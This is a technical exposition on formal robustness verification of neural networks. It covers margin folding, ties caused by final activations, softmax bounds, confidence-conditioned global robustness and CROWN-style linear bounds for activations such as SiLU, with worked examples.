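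Folding the subtraction between logits into the last linear layer can give a tighter bound on the margin. Suppose a network has one hidden value a in [0, 1] and logits z₁ = 2a + 0.5 and z₂ = 2a, and class 1 is correct. Bounding the logits separately puts z₁ in [0.5, 2.5] and z₂ in [0, 2], so the worst margin they allow is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. That would require a to be 0 in one logit and 1 in the other. With folding, the margin is (2 − 2)a + 0.5, which is 0.5 for every a.

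Dropping the activation and folding the layer are separate steps. Suppose the same network ends in a sigmoid:

| Calculation | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Keep the sigmoid, bound each output separately | 0.622 − 0.881 = −0.258 |
| Drop the sigmoid, bound each logit separately | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |
| Drop the sigmoid, fold the last layer | 0.5 |

Removing the sigmoid does not help by itself here. This is true whenever zₜ and zⱼ are bounded by separate intervals, because applying g to the bounds doesn't change whether the lower bound on zₜ is above the upper bound on zⱼ. The gain comes from folding, which requires removing the sigmoid because σ(2a + 0.5) − σ(2a) is not linear in a and the two 2a terms no longer cancel. The true minimum of that difference is about 0.043, so the network with the sigmoid is robust, and the easiest way to prove it is to remove the sigmoid first.

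The size of the gain depends on the weights. Suppose a hidden neuron's interval has half-width r, and the neuron has weight p in the correct class's logit and q in the competitor's. Its contribution lowers the margin bound by (|p| + |q|)r when the logits are bounded separately, but by only |p − q|r when the last layer is folded. Folding therefore improves the bound by twice the smaller of |p| and |q|, times r, if p and q have the same sign, and by nothing if they have opposite signs. In the example, the improvement is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, which raises the bound from −1.5 to 0.5. Folding never makes the bound worse, but it removes only the looseness of the last layer.

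If the uncertainty enters just before the last layer, the folded bound is exact. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) treats this case, perturbing each entry of the final hidden vector by at most ε. The largest possible reduction in the margin is ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights. The decision is robust exactly when, for every competing class, the original margin is larger than this reduction. In the example, both classes have the weight 2, so changing *a* cannot affect the margin.

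Methods that don't compute intervals can also use the row difference. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) bound how fast a margin can change as the input moves. They multiply a bound for all the earlier layers by the length of the vector wₜ − wⱼ.

Folding takes little extra computation. A classifier for ten digits needs nine row differences, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* computes the bounds on earlier neurons once per image and reuses them for every competitor. However, some general statements of the robustness test start from separate bounds on each logit. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, has a theorem that assumes an interval for each logit. The theorem is sound, but it could not certify the example using the intervals above.

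Certified training can use folded bounds as well, even though its loss contains softmax. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is

−ln sₜ = ln(1 + Σ exp(−(zₜ − zⱼ))),

with the sum over all competitors j. It depends only on the logit margins and falls as any of them grows. Lower bounds on the margins therefore give an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is how De Palma and colleagues use them.

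Baharlouei and colleagues show in a small example that a redundant last layer can make verification harder. Their classifiers have several extra "abstain" classes for inputs that look like attacks. An additional layer could merge these classes by taking their maximum, without changing the network's decisions. On 400 data points, IBP failed to verify 13 with the original two-layer network and 21 with the equivalent three-layer one. Keeping softmax causes a similar problem because its outputs must add up to 1, and this link is lost when each output is bounded by a separate interval. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) preserves the link by writing all the outputs as polynomials in shared variables before subtracting them.

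### A final ReLU can turn a clear winner into a tie

ReLU maps every negative number to zero, so it turns the logits (−1, −3) into (0, 0), and a margin of 2 becomes a tie. A proof that the logits are robust therefore doesn't show that the outputs are robust after a final ReLU.

The opposite implication still holds for any monotone g. If g(zₜ) > g(zⱼ), then zₜ > zⱼ, because zₜ ≤ zⱼ would give g(zₜ) ≤ g(zⱼ). So strict robustness of the outputs implies strict robustness of the logits, and any counterexample for the logits is also one for the outputs.

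The implication reverses if a tie counts as robust. Then zₜ ≥ zⱼ gives g(zₜ) ≥ g(zⱼ), so a proof for the logits carries over to the outputs. But a proof for the outputs no longer guarantees robustness for the logits, because the tied outputs (0, 0) can come from logits (−3, −1), where the wrong class has the higher logit.

Requiring a positive margin and accepting a margin of zero are both common. Zhang and colleagues and Tobler and colleagues require a margin strictly above zero or above a positive allowance for change. The formulas of Gowal, De Palma, Baharlouei and their colleagues accept a margin of exactly zero. Baharlouei and colleagues add that under their condition the correct class's logit is always greater than the others, which is true only if there are no ties. The difference rarely matters with linear outputs, since exact ties are rare. But a final ReLU turns negative logits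 into zeros, so every input whose logits are all negative produces a tie.

When classes tie for the highest score, the function that Tobler and colleagues define returns the earliest of them. It would choose the second class from the logits (−3, −1), but the first class after ReLU turns those logits into (0, 0).

Mishandled ties can also be a security problem. Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier certifier, by Leino and colleagues, certified an output as robust whenever all its entries were equal, however large the allowed perturbation. On models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used gradient descent to find inputs that produced all-zero outputs and so received false certificates. Those models had linear outputs, so an attacker had to search for such inputs, but a final ReLU could make them much easier to find.

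A verifier can still drop a final ReLU if it also proves that the correct class's logit zₜ is positive throughout X, because ReLU(zₜ) > ReLU(zⱼ) exactly when zₜ > zⱼ and zₜ > 0. The extra check is equivalent to adding another competing class whose score is always 0, and the last layer folds into this class's margin as it does into the others. In the example, z₁ is at least 0.5, so the network would stay robust with a final ReLU.

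According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, the fully connected MNIST networks in the ERAN benchmark collection end in ten ReLU neurons, while the convolutional ones end in ten linear outputs. The neuron counts are consistent with this. The 6x100 network has 510 units, which is five layers of 100 plus the ten outputs, while the 3,604 units of the small convolutional MNIST network don't include its outputs. On the fully connected networks, a tool that drops the last ReLU could report more images as robust than one that keeps it and requires strict margins.

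*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) also used an MNIST network with a ReLU output layer. One task was to find an image for which the output for the digit 2 exceeded every other output by at least δ. Dropping the ReLU would make this task easier. Logits of −1 for the digit 2 and −3 for every other digit would then be enough for δ = 2, although the network's real outputs would all be zero. Even a strictly increasing final function could change the answer, because it can change the size of the gap between outputs.

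### Different functions for different classes

The proof also requires the same function to be applied to every logit. Suppose the logits are (2, 1.5), and the network multiplies the first by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. Both operations are strictly increasing, but the outputs are (1, 1.5), so the predicted class changes from the first to the second.

Rahimi and colleagues prove that a continuous function acting on each output separately preserves the order of all possible logits only if it applies the same increasing function to every class. Two classes with equal logits must also have equal outputs, whatever the logits' value, so their functions must be the same.

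A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope. If each neuron learns its own slope, the activation can change which logit is largest. For example, slopes of 0.5 and 0.1 turn the logits (−1, −2) into (−0.5, −0.2), which changes the predicted class from the first to the second. Some calibration methods learn a general linear transformation of the logits, which can also change the predicted class.

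The verifier can multiply a linear transformation into the last weight matrix and bias, and then fold the combined layer as before. Nonlinear functions that differ between classes have to stay in the network unless they can be shown in some other way to keep the order on X.

### Ties caused by rounding

Even a final sigmoid can produce ties, because floating-point numbers near 1 are too far apart to distinguish all of its values. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. σ(18) is about 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is closer to 1 than to that number, so it rounds to 1. Logits of 18 and 25 therefore both give exactly 1. In 16-bit half precision, even logits of 9 and 12 tie.

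Softmax is less prone to ties caused by rounding, because saturation pushes the largest output towards 1 and the others towards 0. Two classes tie for first place only if their logits are almost equal, such as 10⁻⁸ and 0. Ties between lower-ranked classes are more likely. With logits of 0, −110 and −120, for example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the last two probabilities to 0. This doesn't affect the predicted class, but it could affect a specification about the two highest-scoring classes.

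The most direct remedy is for the deployed program to choose the class from the logits, so that the function that causes the ties doesn't affect the decision. The logits contain rounding errors too, so the proven margin between them should be larger than those errors.

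## When the last activation has to be kept

A verifier can't always work with the logits instead of the outputs. If the last activation function decreases anywhere, it may reverse the order of two classes, and a proof about the logits can then certify the wrong class. Even a strictly increasing last activation matters when the specification depends on the outputs' values, not just their order.

### A proof for the wrong class

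Take a network with one hidden value a in [0, 1], the logits

z₁ = 2a − 3.5  and  z₂ = 2a − 4,

and a final SiLU. The logit margin z₁ − z₂ is 0.5 for every a, so a verifier that drops the SiLU certifies class 1. But z₁ lies in [−3.5, −1.5] and z₂ in [−4, −2], and SiLU falls on both intervals, so the larger logit always gives the smaller output. At a = 0 the outputs are −0.103 and −0.072, and at a = 1 they are −0.274 and −0.238. Class 2 wins for every a, by between 0.031 and 0.049.

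If the correct class is 1, the verifier reports perfect robustness for a network that misclassifies every input. If the correct class is 2, it reports a counterexample although none exists.

Running the real network on the unperturbed input would reveal the error here, but this test isn't enough in general. If a ranges over [0, 3] instead, the unperturbed input is the midpoint, a = 1.5. The logits there are −0.5 and −1, and the network with its SiLU chooses class 1, as the logits suggest. But class 2 wins for every a below about 1.23, even though the logit margin is still 0.5 everywhere.

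Adding softmax after the SiLU wouldn't help, because softmax keeps the order of the SiLU outputs. If SiLU appears only in the hidden layers and the last layer is linear, the verifier can compare logits as usual.

### When dropping the activation is still valid

SiLU has its minimum at −1.2785 and is strictly increasing from there. If every logit the network can produce on X is at least −1.2785, SiLU preserves their order and the verifier can drop the activation.

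The verifier can check this before choosing a specification. It already has bounds on the last hidden layer, and one more step of interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on each logit. If all these lower bounds are at least −1.278, dropping the SiLU is valid. (The SiLU's minimum is at about −1.27846, so the rounded value −1.2785 would be slightly too low for this test.) If the check fails, the order may still always be preserved, since the bounds may be loose.

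A second check needs a bound on only one logit. If the correct class's logit zₜ is at least 0 throughout X, SiLU can't change whether the correct class beats a competitor. A competitor with a negative logit loses with or without SiLU, because its output is also negative. If the competitor's logit is at least 0, SiLU preserves the order of the two logits because it is strictly increasing from 0 upwards. The check also works for GELU and Mish, which are likewise negative for negative logits and strictly increasing from 0 upwards.

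If every logit lies at or below the minimum, SiLU reverses their order, and the verifier only has to change the sign of the margin. In the example with a in [0, 1], z₁ − z₂ = 0.5 proves that class 2 wins. The same approach works for other functions. The Gaussian keeps the order of logits that are all negative and reverses that of logits that are all positive. Sine keeps the order of logits between −π/2 and π/2.

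### Bounding a difference of nonlinear functions

When none of these checks succeeds, the verifier has to bound the output margin itself:

f(wₜ · h + bₜ) − f(wⱼ · h + bⱼ).

The verifier can no longer combine the last linear layer and the subtraction into one linear function, because f is applied between them. It can compute the exact range of each output separately, but this ignores how they vary together. In the example, y₁ lies in [−0.2736, −0.1026] and y₂ in [−0.2384, −0.0719], so the lower bound on y₂ − y₁ is −0.2384 + 0.1026 = −0.1358. The true minimum is 0.031, so class 2 always wins, but this bound is too loose to prove it. Dividing [0, 1] into five equal parts and repeating the calculation on each does prove it. Four parts are too few, because the lower bound is then exactly 0.

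Some papers already define networks in a way that allows this. Meyer lets the last layer have its own activation, so a linear output is the special case in which that activation is the identity. Dvijotham and colleagues write the specification as cᵀy + d ≤ 0, where y is the output after the last activation. For robustness, c is −1 for the correct class, 1 for the competitor and 0 elsewhere. Li and colleagues likewise subtract post-activations to get the margin. Both papers call these outputs logits, which is accurate only if the last activation is the identity.

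In these definitions, the specification vector c multiplies the last post-activations as a row of weights in another layer would. A verifier can therefore treat the last activation as a hidden one, followed by an extra linear layer with a single output. For example, Li and colleagues' decomposition replaces the next weight matrix W with [W, −W], so here it replaces c with [c, −c].

The dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues works in the same way. It maximises μz − λf(z) for a hidden neuron. For an output neuron, −c replaces λ, so the method maximises μz + cf(z), with the multiplier μ still adjustable. It doesn't need an interval for the last post-activation, so the endpoint error in its hidden-layer intervals doesn't occur at this step.

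This method can prove the example without splitting. To show that y₁ − y₂ is always negative, add the term μ(z₁ − z₂ − 0.5), which is zero for every real run of the network. Then let z₁ and z₂ vary independently within their intervals. The expression to maximise separates into

[f(z₁) + μz₁] − [f(z₂) + μz₂] − 0.5μ.

With μ = 0.083, the largest value of the first bracket is about −0.3909 and the smallest value of the second is about −0.4044. The upper bound is therefore −0.3909 + 0.4044 − 0.0415 = −0.028, close to the true maximum of −0.031, so class 2 always wins. The extra term removes most of the looseness that comes from using separate intervals, because it penalises pairs of z₁ and z₂ values that no single a could produce.

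Classifiers with a non-monotone last activation seem to be rare. Meyer describes monotone activations as the most commonly used, but gives no count. A final SiLU could still appear by accident, for instance if a loop in the code applies the same activation after every layer. Checking the exported network before leaving out the last activation would catch this.

### When the output values matter

Output values matter more often than non-monotone outputs do. A regression network predicts a quantity, so its specification usually limits that quantity. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, consider a network that predicts the next state of a damped pendulum from its current height h and angular velocity ω, among other inputs. The pendulum's energy is

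E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is its mass, l its length and g the gravitational acceleration. Damping only removes energy, so the predicted state should never have more energy than the current one. This specification is quadratic in both the inputs and the outputs. To keep the problem convex, Qin and colleagues replace each product of two values with a new variable and derive its limits from the values' known bounds.

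If such a network ended in tanh, leaving out the tanh would change the predicted energy. For example, tanh maps a pre-activation of 2 to a velocity of 0.964. Using 2 as the velocity would make the kinetic energy 4.3 times as large as it should be.

The last activation also has to be kept when it produces a controller's command. Suppose the command is u = tanh(z), with z in [1, 4]. Then u lies in [0.762, 0.999], an interval of width 0.24, while the interval for z has width 3. The system's safety depends on how u moves it, so a verifier that used z instead of u would compute the wrong set of future states.

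Some value specifications do translate back to the logits. If g is continuous and strictly increasing and c is one of its values, then g(z) ≥ c exactly when z ≥ g⁻¹(c). For a sigmoid,

σ(z) ≥ 0.9  exactly when  z ≥ ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197.

A verifier can drop the sigmoid if it also changes the threshold, and the specification stays linear. For a tanh controller with output u = tanh(z), the limit u ≤ 0.5 becomes z ≤ 0.549.

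Inversion works for one output at a time. The gap between logits z₁ and z₂ needed to satisfy σ(z₁) − σ(z₂) ≥ 0.1 depends on their values, so the requirement can't be replaced with a fixed gap. For a non-monotone function, even a threshold on one output can allow two separate ranges of z. SiLU's output is at least −0.2 on either side of its dip, so the verifier has to show that z stays outside the interval in between.

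### Why a softmax threshold isn't linear

A classifier's confidence is its highest softmax output. With two classes, softmax is a sigmoid of the logit difference, so a confidence of at least 0.9 for class 1 means z₁ − z₂ ≥ ln 9. With more classes, sᵢ ≥ τ is equivalent to

zᵢ − ln Σ(j ≠ i) exp(zⱼ) ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

The second term on the left, the log-sum-exp of the competing logits, is nonlinear. The condition implies that zᵢ exceeds every competing logit by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), but gaps of that size don't guarantee a confidence of τ. For τ = 0.9, the gap is ln 9. If class i leads each of two competitors by ln 9, its confidence is 9/(9 + 1 + 1) = 0.818, and with nine competitors it is 0.5. In a ten-class network, a lead of ln 81 ≈ 4.39 over every competitor guarantees a confidence of at least 0.9, but this is stricter than necessary when the competitors' logits are unequal.

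Qin and colleagues avoid the fraction in softmax by multiplying it out. One of their specifications allows a classifier to confuse similar classes, such as hamster and mouse, more than dissimilar ones. It assigns a distance dⱼ to each wrong class and requires the expected distance, Σ dⱼsⱼ, to be at most ε. Multiplying by the positive denominator of softmax gives

Σ exp(zⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0.

This is now a weighted sum of exponentials. Qin and colleagues allow each exponential to take any value between the curve and the straight line joining its endpoints over the logit's interval. The resulting problem is convex, so a solver can find its maximum. A limit on the confidence in one class is a special case, with a distance of 1 for that class, 0 for the others and ε equal to the limit.

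### Networks that average probabilities

Softmax can even change the chosen class if a system averages the probabilities of several networks. Suppose three networks have logit margins z₁ − z₂ of 6, −2 and −2. The average margin is 0.67, so averaging the logits would select class 1. But the networks' probabilities for class 1 are 0.998, 0.119 and 0.119, which average 0.412, so the system chooses class 2. A proof about the average logits would therefore apply to a different classifier.

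In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) verify Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random variables, and Monte Carlo dropout networks, whose neurons switch off at random. Both make predictions by averaging the softmax outputs over the random choices, so the robustness specification concerns the expected difference between two softmax outputs. A second specification limits the expected confidence on inputs unlike the training data, where a network should be unsure.

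Their method extends the Lagrangian relaxation described above, which multiplies each violated equation by a number. The extension instead uses a function of the neurons' values, which can take account of their probability distribution. On a Bayesian network for MNIST, this raised the share of images proven robust from 60.2% with earlier methods to 74.6%.

For the second specification, Berrada and colleagues measured how well a network's confidence separates CIFAR-10 images, which the network had trained on, from CIFAR-100 images. They used the certified AUC, a guaranteed lower bound on the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a random CIFAR-100 image. For a dropout network, this bound rose from 0% to 29%. That is a large gain over no guarantee, but guessing would achieve 50%, so the result is still far from proving that the detector is useful.

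### Convex bounds on softmax

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, give bounds on the softmax outputs themselves. They look for lower bounds that are convex functions of the logits and upper bounds that are concave. The points between two such bounds form a convex set, so they fit into the same optimisation problems as relaxed hidden layers. They write the first softmax output as

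s₁ = 1/q,  where q = 1 + Σ(j ≥ 2) exp(zⱼ − z₁).

The simplest bounds on s₁ are constants. Setting every difference zⱼ − z₁ to its upper bound gives the lowest possible s₁, and setting every difference to its lower bound gives the highest. But these bounds don't show how s₁ changes with the logits.

Earlier work on transformers bounded each exponential in q with straight lines, then did the same for 1/q, losing accuracy at both steps. Wei and colleagues observe that both functions are convex, so they can serve as their own lower bounds, and only the upper bounds need straight lines. The resulting bounds are called exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds.

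Wei and colleagues' other bounds start from s₁ = exp(−ln q). The function ln q is a log-sum-exp, which is convex, so −ln q is concave. For the upper bound, they keep −ln q exact and replace only the outer exponential with a straight line. For the lower bound, they keep the exponential exact and replace −ln q with a convex function below it. With two classes, that convex function is a straight line.

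To see the difference, take two classes with z₂ − z₁ in [−2, 2]. At the midpoint the logits are equal and s₁ is 0.5. The formulas give these bounds there:

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal (ER) | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp (LSE) | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound is worse than the constant one at this point because it involves two approximations. Wei and colleagues prove that the LSE upper bound is never looser than the ER upper bound. For two classes, they prove the same about the lower bounds, but with more classes either lower bound may be tighter.

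The comparison used average gaps on 100 randomly generated logit regions, with 1,000 points sampled from each. The LSE upper bound was consistently about twice as tight as the ER upper bound. When s₁ tended to be small, the linear upper bound was at least ten times looser than the constant one.

They then verified how badly small perturbations could damage a deep ensemble's probability estimates. Each ensemble averaged the softmax outputs of five networks. They measured damage with the negative log-likelihood (−ln of the probability given to the correct class) and the Brier score (the sum of squared errors over all the class probabilities). Lower is better for both. The table gives upper bounds on the average worst score over the first 100 test images, when each pixel can change by 2/256 of its range.

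| Data and score | Unperturbed score | Linear bounds | ER lower, LSE upper | LSE bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, log-likelihood | 0.105 | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.251 |
| MNIST, Brier | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| CIFAR-10, log-likelihood | 1.538 | 2.118 | 2.014 | 2.028 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier | 0.690 | 0.971 | 0.917 | 0.920 |

The new bounds are tighter in every row, but not by much. On log-likelihood, the best of them cuts the certified increase over the unperturbed score by 9% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. All the methods use the same linear relaxation for the hidden ReLU layers, which may explain much of the remaining looseness.

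The improvement also raised the average computation time per image, from 10.9 seconds with linear bounds to about 92 seconds on MNIST, and from 19.5 to about 95 seconds on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and suggest that a specialised one could be faster. They also applied linear versions of the bounds to softmax inside attention layers.

### Properties that apply only to confident predictions

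Confidence thresholds also help state robustness over a whole input space instead of around one image. No useful classifier can give every pair of nearby inputs the same class, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore require the same class only when the network's confidence on one of the two inputs exceeds a threshold.

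The paper's verifier runs two copies of the network side by side in Marabou, a solver for piecewise-linear networks. Marabou can't represent softmax, so the verifier has to approximate it. The softmax confidence of class i is the sigmoid σ of its logit minus the log-sum-exp of the n − 1 competing logits. That log-sum-exp is at least the largest competing logit and exceeds it by at most ln(n − 1). If class i's logit exceeds the largest competing logit by G, its confidence therefore lies between σ(G − ln(n − 1)) and σ(G). The paper prints the lower bound with a plus sign, which would make it too high. The verifier then replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight segments.

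The approximation is exact for two classes apart from the error in the segments, but it gets worse with more classes. The gap between the two sigmoids can reach

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²,

which is 0.33 for five classes and 0.5 for ten. To prove robustness at a true confidence of 0.9 with five classes, the verifier must prove it in the approximate network at about 0.56. With ten classes the approximate threshold falls below 0.5, where the soundness theorem no longer applies.

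Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people. On German credit data, they proved the network robust above a confidence of 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7. They also tested whether changing a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity could change a confident decision. For a network that predicts reoffending, they found counterexamples for ethnicity even at a threshold of 0.99 and reported a proof at 0.999, after almost three hours. However, the segments in the approximate network can be off by 0.005, so the theorem requires the real network's threshold to be at least 0.01 higher than the approximate network's. If 0.999 was the approximate network's threshold, the real network's would have to be above 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about the real network.

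A later tool, TwoSafe, uses a simpler approximation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) replaces "confidence above τ" with the linear condition that the winning logit leads every other by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Every input with a confidence above τ meets this condition, but so do some with a lower confidence, down to 0.69 with five classes and τ = 0.9. The proof therefore covers more pairs of inputs than necessary, which is sound because confidence appears only in the "if" part of the specification. The same replacement would be unsound in a proof that the confidence is always at least 0.9.

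TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the two runs directly, instead of bounding each run and subtracting the bounds. It represents the possible values as a zonotope, the set of points reachable from a centre by moving limited distances along fixed directions. Both runs share some of these directions, which keeps the information that their inputs are close.

The 2026 paper also introduces a weaker, symmetric property, which forbids a change of class only if the network is confident on both inputs. For example, a network with one input x and logits (x, 0) has a confidence of at least 0.75 when x is at least ln 3 ≈ 1.10 or at most −1.10. Confident inputs of different classes are therefore at least 2.20 apart, so the symmetric property holds for perturbations of up to 1.5. The original property fails, because x = 1.1 is confidently in class 1 while −0.4, which is 1.5 away, is in class 2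 with low confidence. The weaker property makes sense if a person reviews the uncertain cases.

On a particle-classification network with 80 hidden neurons and five classes, TwoSafe proved the original property for τ = 0.9 and perturbations of 0.001 in 0.7 seconds. At τ = 0.8, it reached the two-hour limit on the original property but proved the symmetric property in 58 seconds. The 2024 method reported false counterexamples in all these cases, which Athavale and colleagues attribute to its coarser treatment of softmax. On an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, TwoSafe proved the original property for τ = 0.6 in 1.4 seconds, while the 2024 method ran out of memory.

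## Linear bounds: curvature, negative slopes and lines for arbitrary functions

Intervals are loose because they don't record which neurons depend on the same input. A linear relaxation keeps part of this information. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u], the relaxation replaces the activation function f with one straight line below the curve and one above it:

a_L z + b_L ≤ f(z) ≤ a_U z + b_U  for every z in [l, u].

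The bounds on f(z) now depend on z, so terms from different neurons can cancel. The definition doesn't require f to be monotone. A verifier only needs to find two valid lines, and how hard this is depends mostly on the curvature of f.

### Backward substitution

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts at the output and works back to the input. To find a lower bound on a margin, it first writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's post-activations, Σ cᵢhᵢ + d. It then replaces each hᵢ with a line in zᵢ:

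- if cᵢ ≥ 0, the lower line, because a smaller hᵢ makes the sum smaller;
- if cᵢ < 0, the upper line, because a larger hᵢ makes the sum smaller.

The result is linear in the pre-activations, which are linear in the post-activations of the layer before. Multiplying out gives a new coefficient for each of these post-activations, and the method repeats the step until only the input x remains. For an upper bound, the two choices swap.

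At the end, the margin is at least A · x + k for some vector A and constant k. If each entry of x lies within ε of the matching entry of c, the smallest value of this expression is A · c − ε Σ|Aᵢ| + k.

The background's example network, which returns the larger of its two inputs, shows the gain over intervals. With x₁ in [2, 4] and x₂ in [1, 3], only the first ReLU is uncertain, since its pre-activation z = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 3]. The line above it is 0.75(z + 1), and z itself is a valid line below. The other two neurons contribute exactly x₂. The output is therefore at most

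0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + x₂ = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.75 ≤ 4.5,

and at least (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁ ≥ 2. IBP gave [1, 6], backward substitution gives [2, 4.5], and the true range is [2, 4].

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both ReLU lines the same slope, which here would loosen the lower bound from 2 to 1.75. CROWN chooses the lower line's slope based on each neuron's interval, which raised the perturbation size it could certify on large ReLU networks by up to 26%.

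CROWN needs an interval for every pre-activation before it can draw lines. It computes these intervals by treating each hidden neuron in turn as an output, so the work for m layers of n neurons grows as m²n³.

### What CROWN means by general activation functions

Zhang and colleagues define CROWN's bounding lines as α(z + β) and require the slope α to be non-negative, although the paper's title refers to certification "with General Activation Functions". They say the restriction is "for ease of exposition" and that their theorem extends easily to negative slopes.

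The theorem's formulas also work for lines that slope down, because its proof never uses the sign of the slope α. The proof multiplies the inequality between f and its two lines by a coefficient, and reverses the inequality if that coefficient is negative.

However, the theorem assumes that valid lines are already known. The paper works them out for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan, and says that leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus can be handled similarly. All seven are monotone. The rules for sigmoid, tanh and arctan depend on whether the interval is below 0, above 0 or on both sides of it, because these functions are convex below 0 and concave above it.

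SiLU doesn't fit these rules. For a negative interval, the sigmoid rule allows the tangent at any point of the interval as the lower line. On [−5, 0], SiLU is concave at the midpoint, so the tangent there is not a valid lower line. At z = −5, the tangent is 0.059 and SiLU is −0.033.

Meyer says that neither CROWN nor VeriNet, a verifier for S-shaped functions such as sigmoid, can handle SiLU. This refers to the tools without additions, and Meyer notes that CROWN is compatible with general activations if users supply their own treatment of them. The claim is consistent with the CROWN paper, because the theorem by Zhang and colleagues covers SiLU once someone supplies the lines, but their 2018 paper gives none for it. VeriNet's limitation is of the same kind, since its lines are designed for S-shaped curves.

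### Lines that slope down

Restricting the lines to non-negative slopes would make the bounds much looser wherever an activation decreases. Suppose f decreases throughout [l, u]. An upper line must be at least f(l) at l, so with a non-negative slope it is at least f(l) on the whole interval. Likewise, a lower line with a non-negative slope is at most f(u) on the whole interval. The tightest such lines are therefore the horizontal lines at f(l) and f(u), which are the interval bounds.

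On [−5, −2], SiLU falls from −0.0335 to −0.2384. Horizontal lines at these heights enclose an area of 0.615. The chord joining the curve's endpoints is a valid lower line, and the tangent at −3.5 is a valid upper line. Their slopes are −0.068 and −0.070, and the area between them is 0.100, about a sixth of the area between the horizontal lines.

Negative slopes require more care in methods that work forwards. ReluVal gives each neuron a lower and an upper equation in the network's input, L(x) ≤ z ≤ U(x), and updates both layer by layer. With an upper line a_U z + b_U, the new upper equation is a_U U(x) + b_U if a_U is positive. If a_U is negative, it must be a_U L(x) + b_U, because the line is then highest at the smallest z. Similarly, the new lower equation must use U(x) instead of L(x) if the lower line has a negative slope. ReLU's lines never slope down, so a verifier written for ReLU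 can leave out these swaps and still be correct.

Omitting the swap is unsound for SiLU. In one example, the upper line is the tangent at −3.5, and at some input L(x) = −4, U(x) = −3 and the real pre-activation is −4. The neuron then outputs −0.0719. The correct equation gives an upper bound of −0.0675, but without the swap the bound is −0.1377, which is below the real output.

Backward substitution avoids this error because it tracks the sign of each accumulated coefficient. Suppose the output is f(z), where z lies in [−5, −2] and equals an earlier post-activation h plus a constant. To bound the output from below, the method uses the chord, whose slope is −0.068. This makes the coefficient of h negative, so the method uses the upper line for h. A method that used only the signs of the weights, which are both positive, would wrongly use the lower line.

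### Lines that lie flat

The form α(z + β) also can't represent a horizontal line at any height other than 0, because when α = 0 the expression is 0 whatever β is. This doesn't matter for ReLU, whose only horizontal line is at 0, or for sigmoid and tanh, whose tangents and chords always slope up. It does matter for SiLU, whose tangent at its minimum is horizontal at −0.2785.

A program that computes β from the tangent point d, using β = f(d)/α − d, would divide by zero there because α = 0. In standard floating-point arithmetic the result is −∞, and multiplying it by α gives "not a number".

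In a footnote to the CROWN paper's table of upper lines, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the intercept αβ directly as f(d) − αd when α is close to 0. They recommend this to avoid numerical problems, but it also allows the missing horizontal lines, because the program then stores a slope and an intercept. A horizontal line at −0.2785, for example, has slope 0 and intercept −0.2785. Later papers generally write the lines as az + b from the start.

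### Why curvature matters more than monotonicity

Whether f rises or falls, its chord lies above it and every tangent lies below it where f is convex, and the reverse holds where f is concave.

SiLU, for example, is convex on [−2, 1], although it falls and then rises there. Its chord is therefore a valid upper bound and any tangent is a valid lower bound, as for the exponential function. Sigmoid is strictly increasing on [−2, 2] but harder to bound, because the curve is below its chord on the left and above it on the right.

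SiLU can be harder to bound where it is monotone. It increases throughout [1, 5] but changes from convex to concave at z = 2.3994. At z = 3, the chord between the endpoints is at 2.849 and the function is at 2.858, so the chord isn't a valid upper line.

Adding a linear term makes the point more generally. SiLU's slope is never below −0.0998, so

g(z) = SiLU(z) + 0.1z

is strictly increasing. A line lies below SiLU exactly when the same line plus 0.1z lies below g, and the same is true above the curve. The best lines for the two functions therefore leave the same gap at every z, even though one function is monotone and the other isn't.

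A linear verifier restricted to increasing functions could therefore also treat SiLU as g(z) − 0.1z without losing accuracy. Interval arithmetic would be less accurate because it would bound g(z) and −0.1z separately, as it does with the two parts of a Jordan decomposition.

### Lines for GELU

GELU and SiLU are concave, then convex, then concave again, but on any interval [l, u] that contains 0, the chord is a valid upper line for either function. Both have the form f(z) = z · G(z), where the gate G increases from 0 to 1. For z between 0 and u, G(z) ≤ G(u), so f(z) ≤ G(u)z. For z between l and 0, G(z) ≥ G(l) and z is negative, so f(z) ≤ G(l)z. The curve therefore lies on or below two segments that meet at the origin. The right-hand segment is steeper, so both segments lie below the chord that joins their outer ends.

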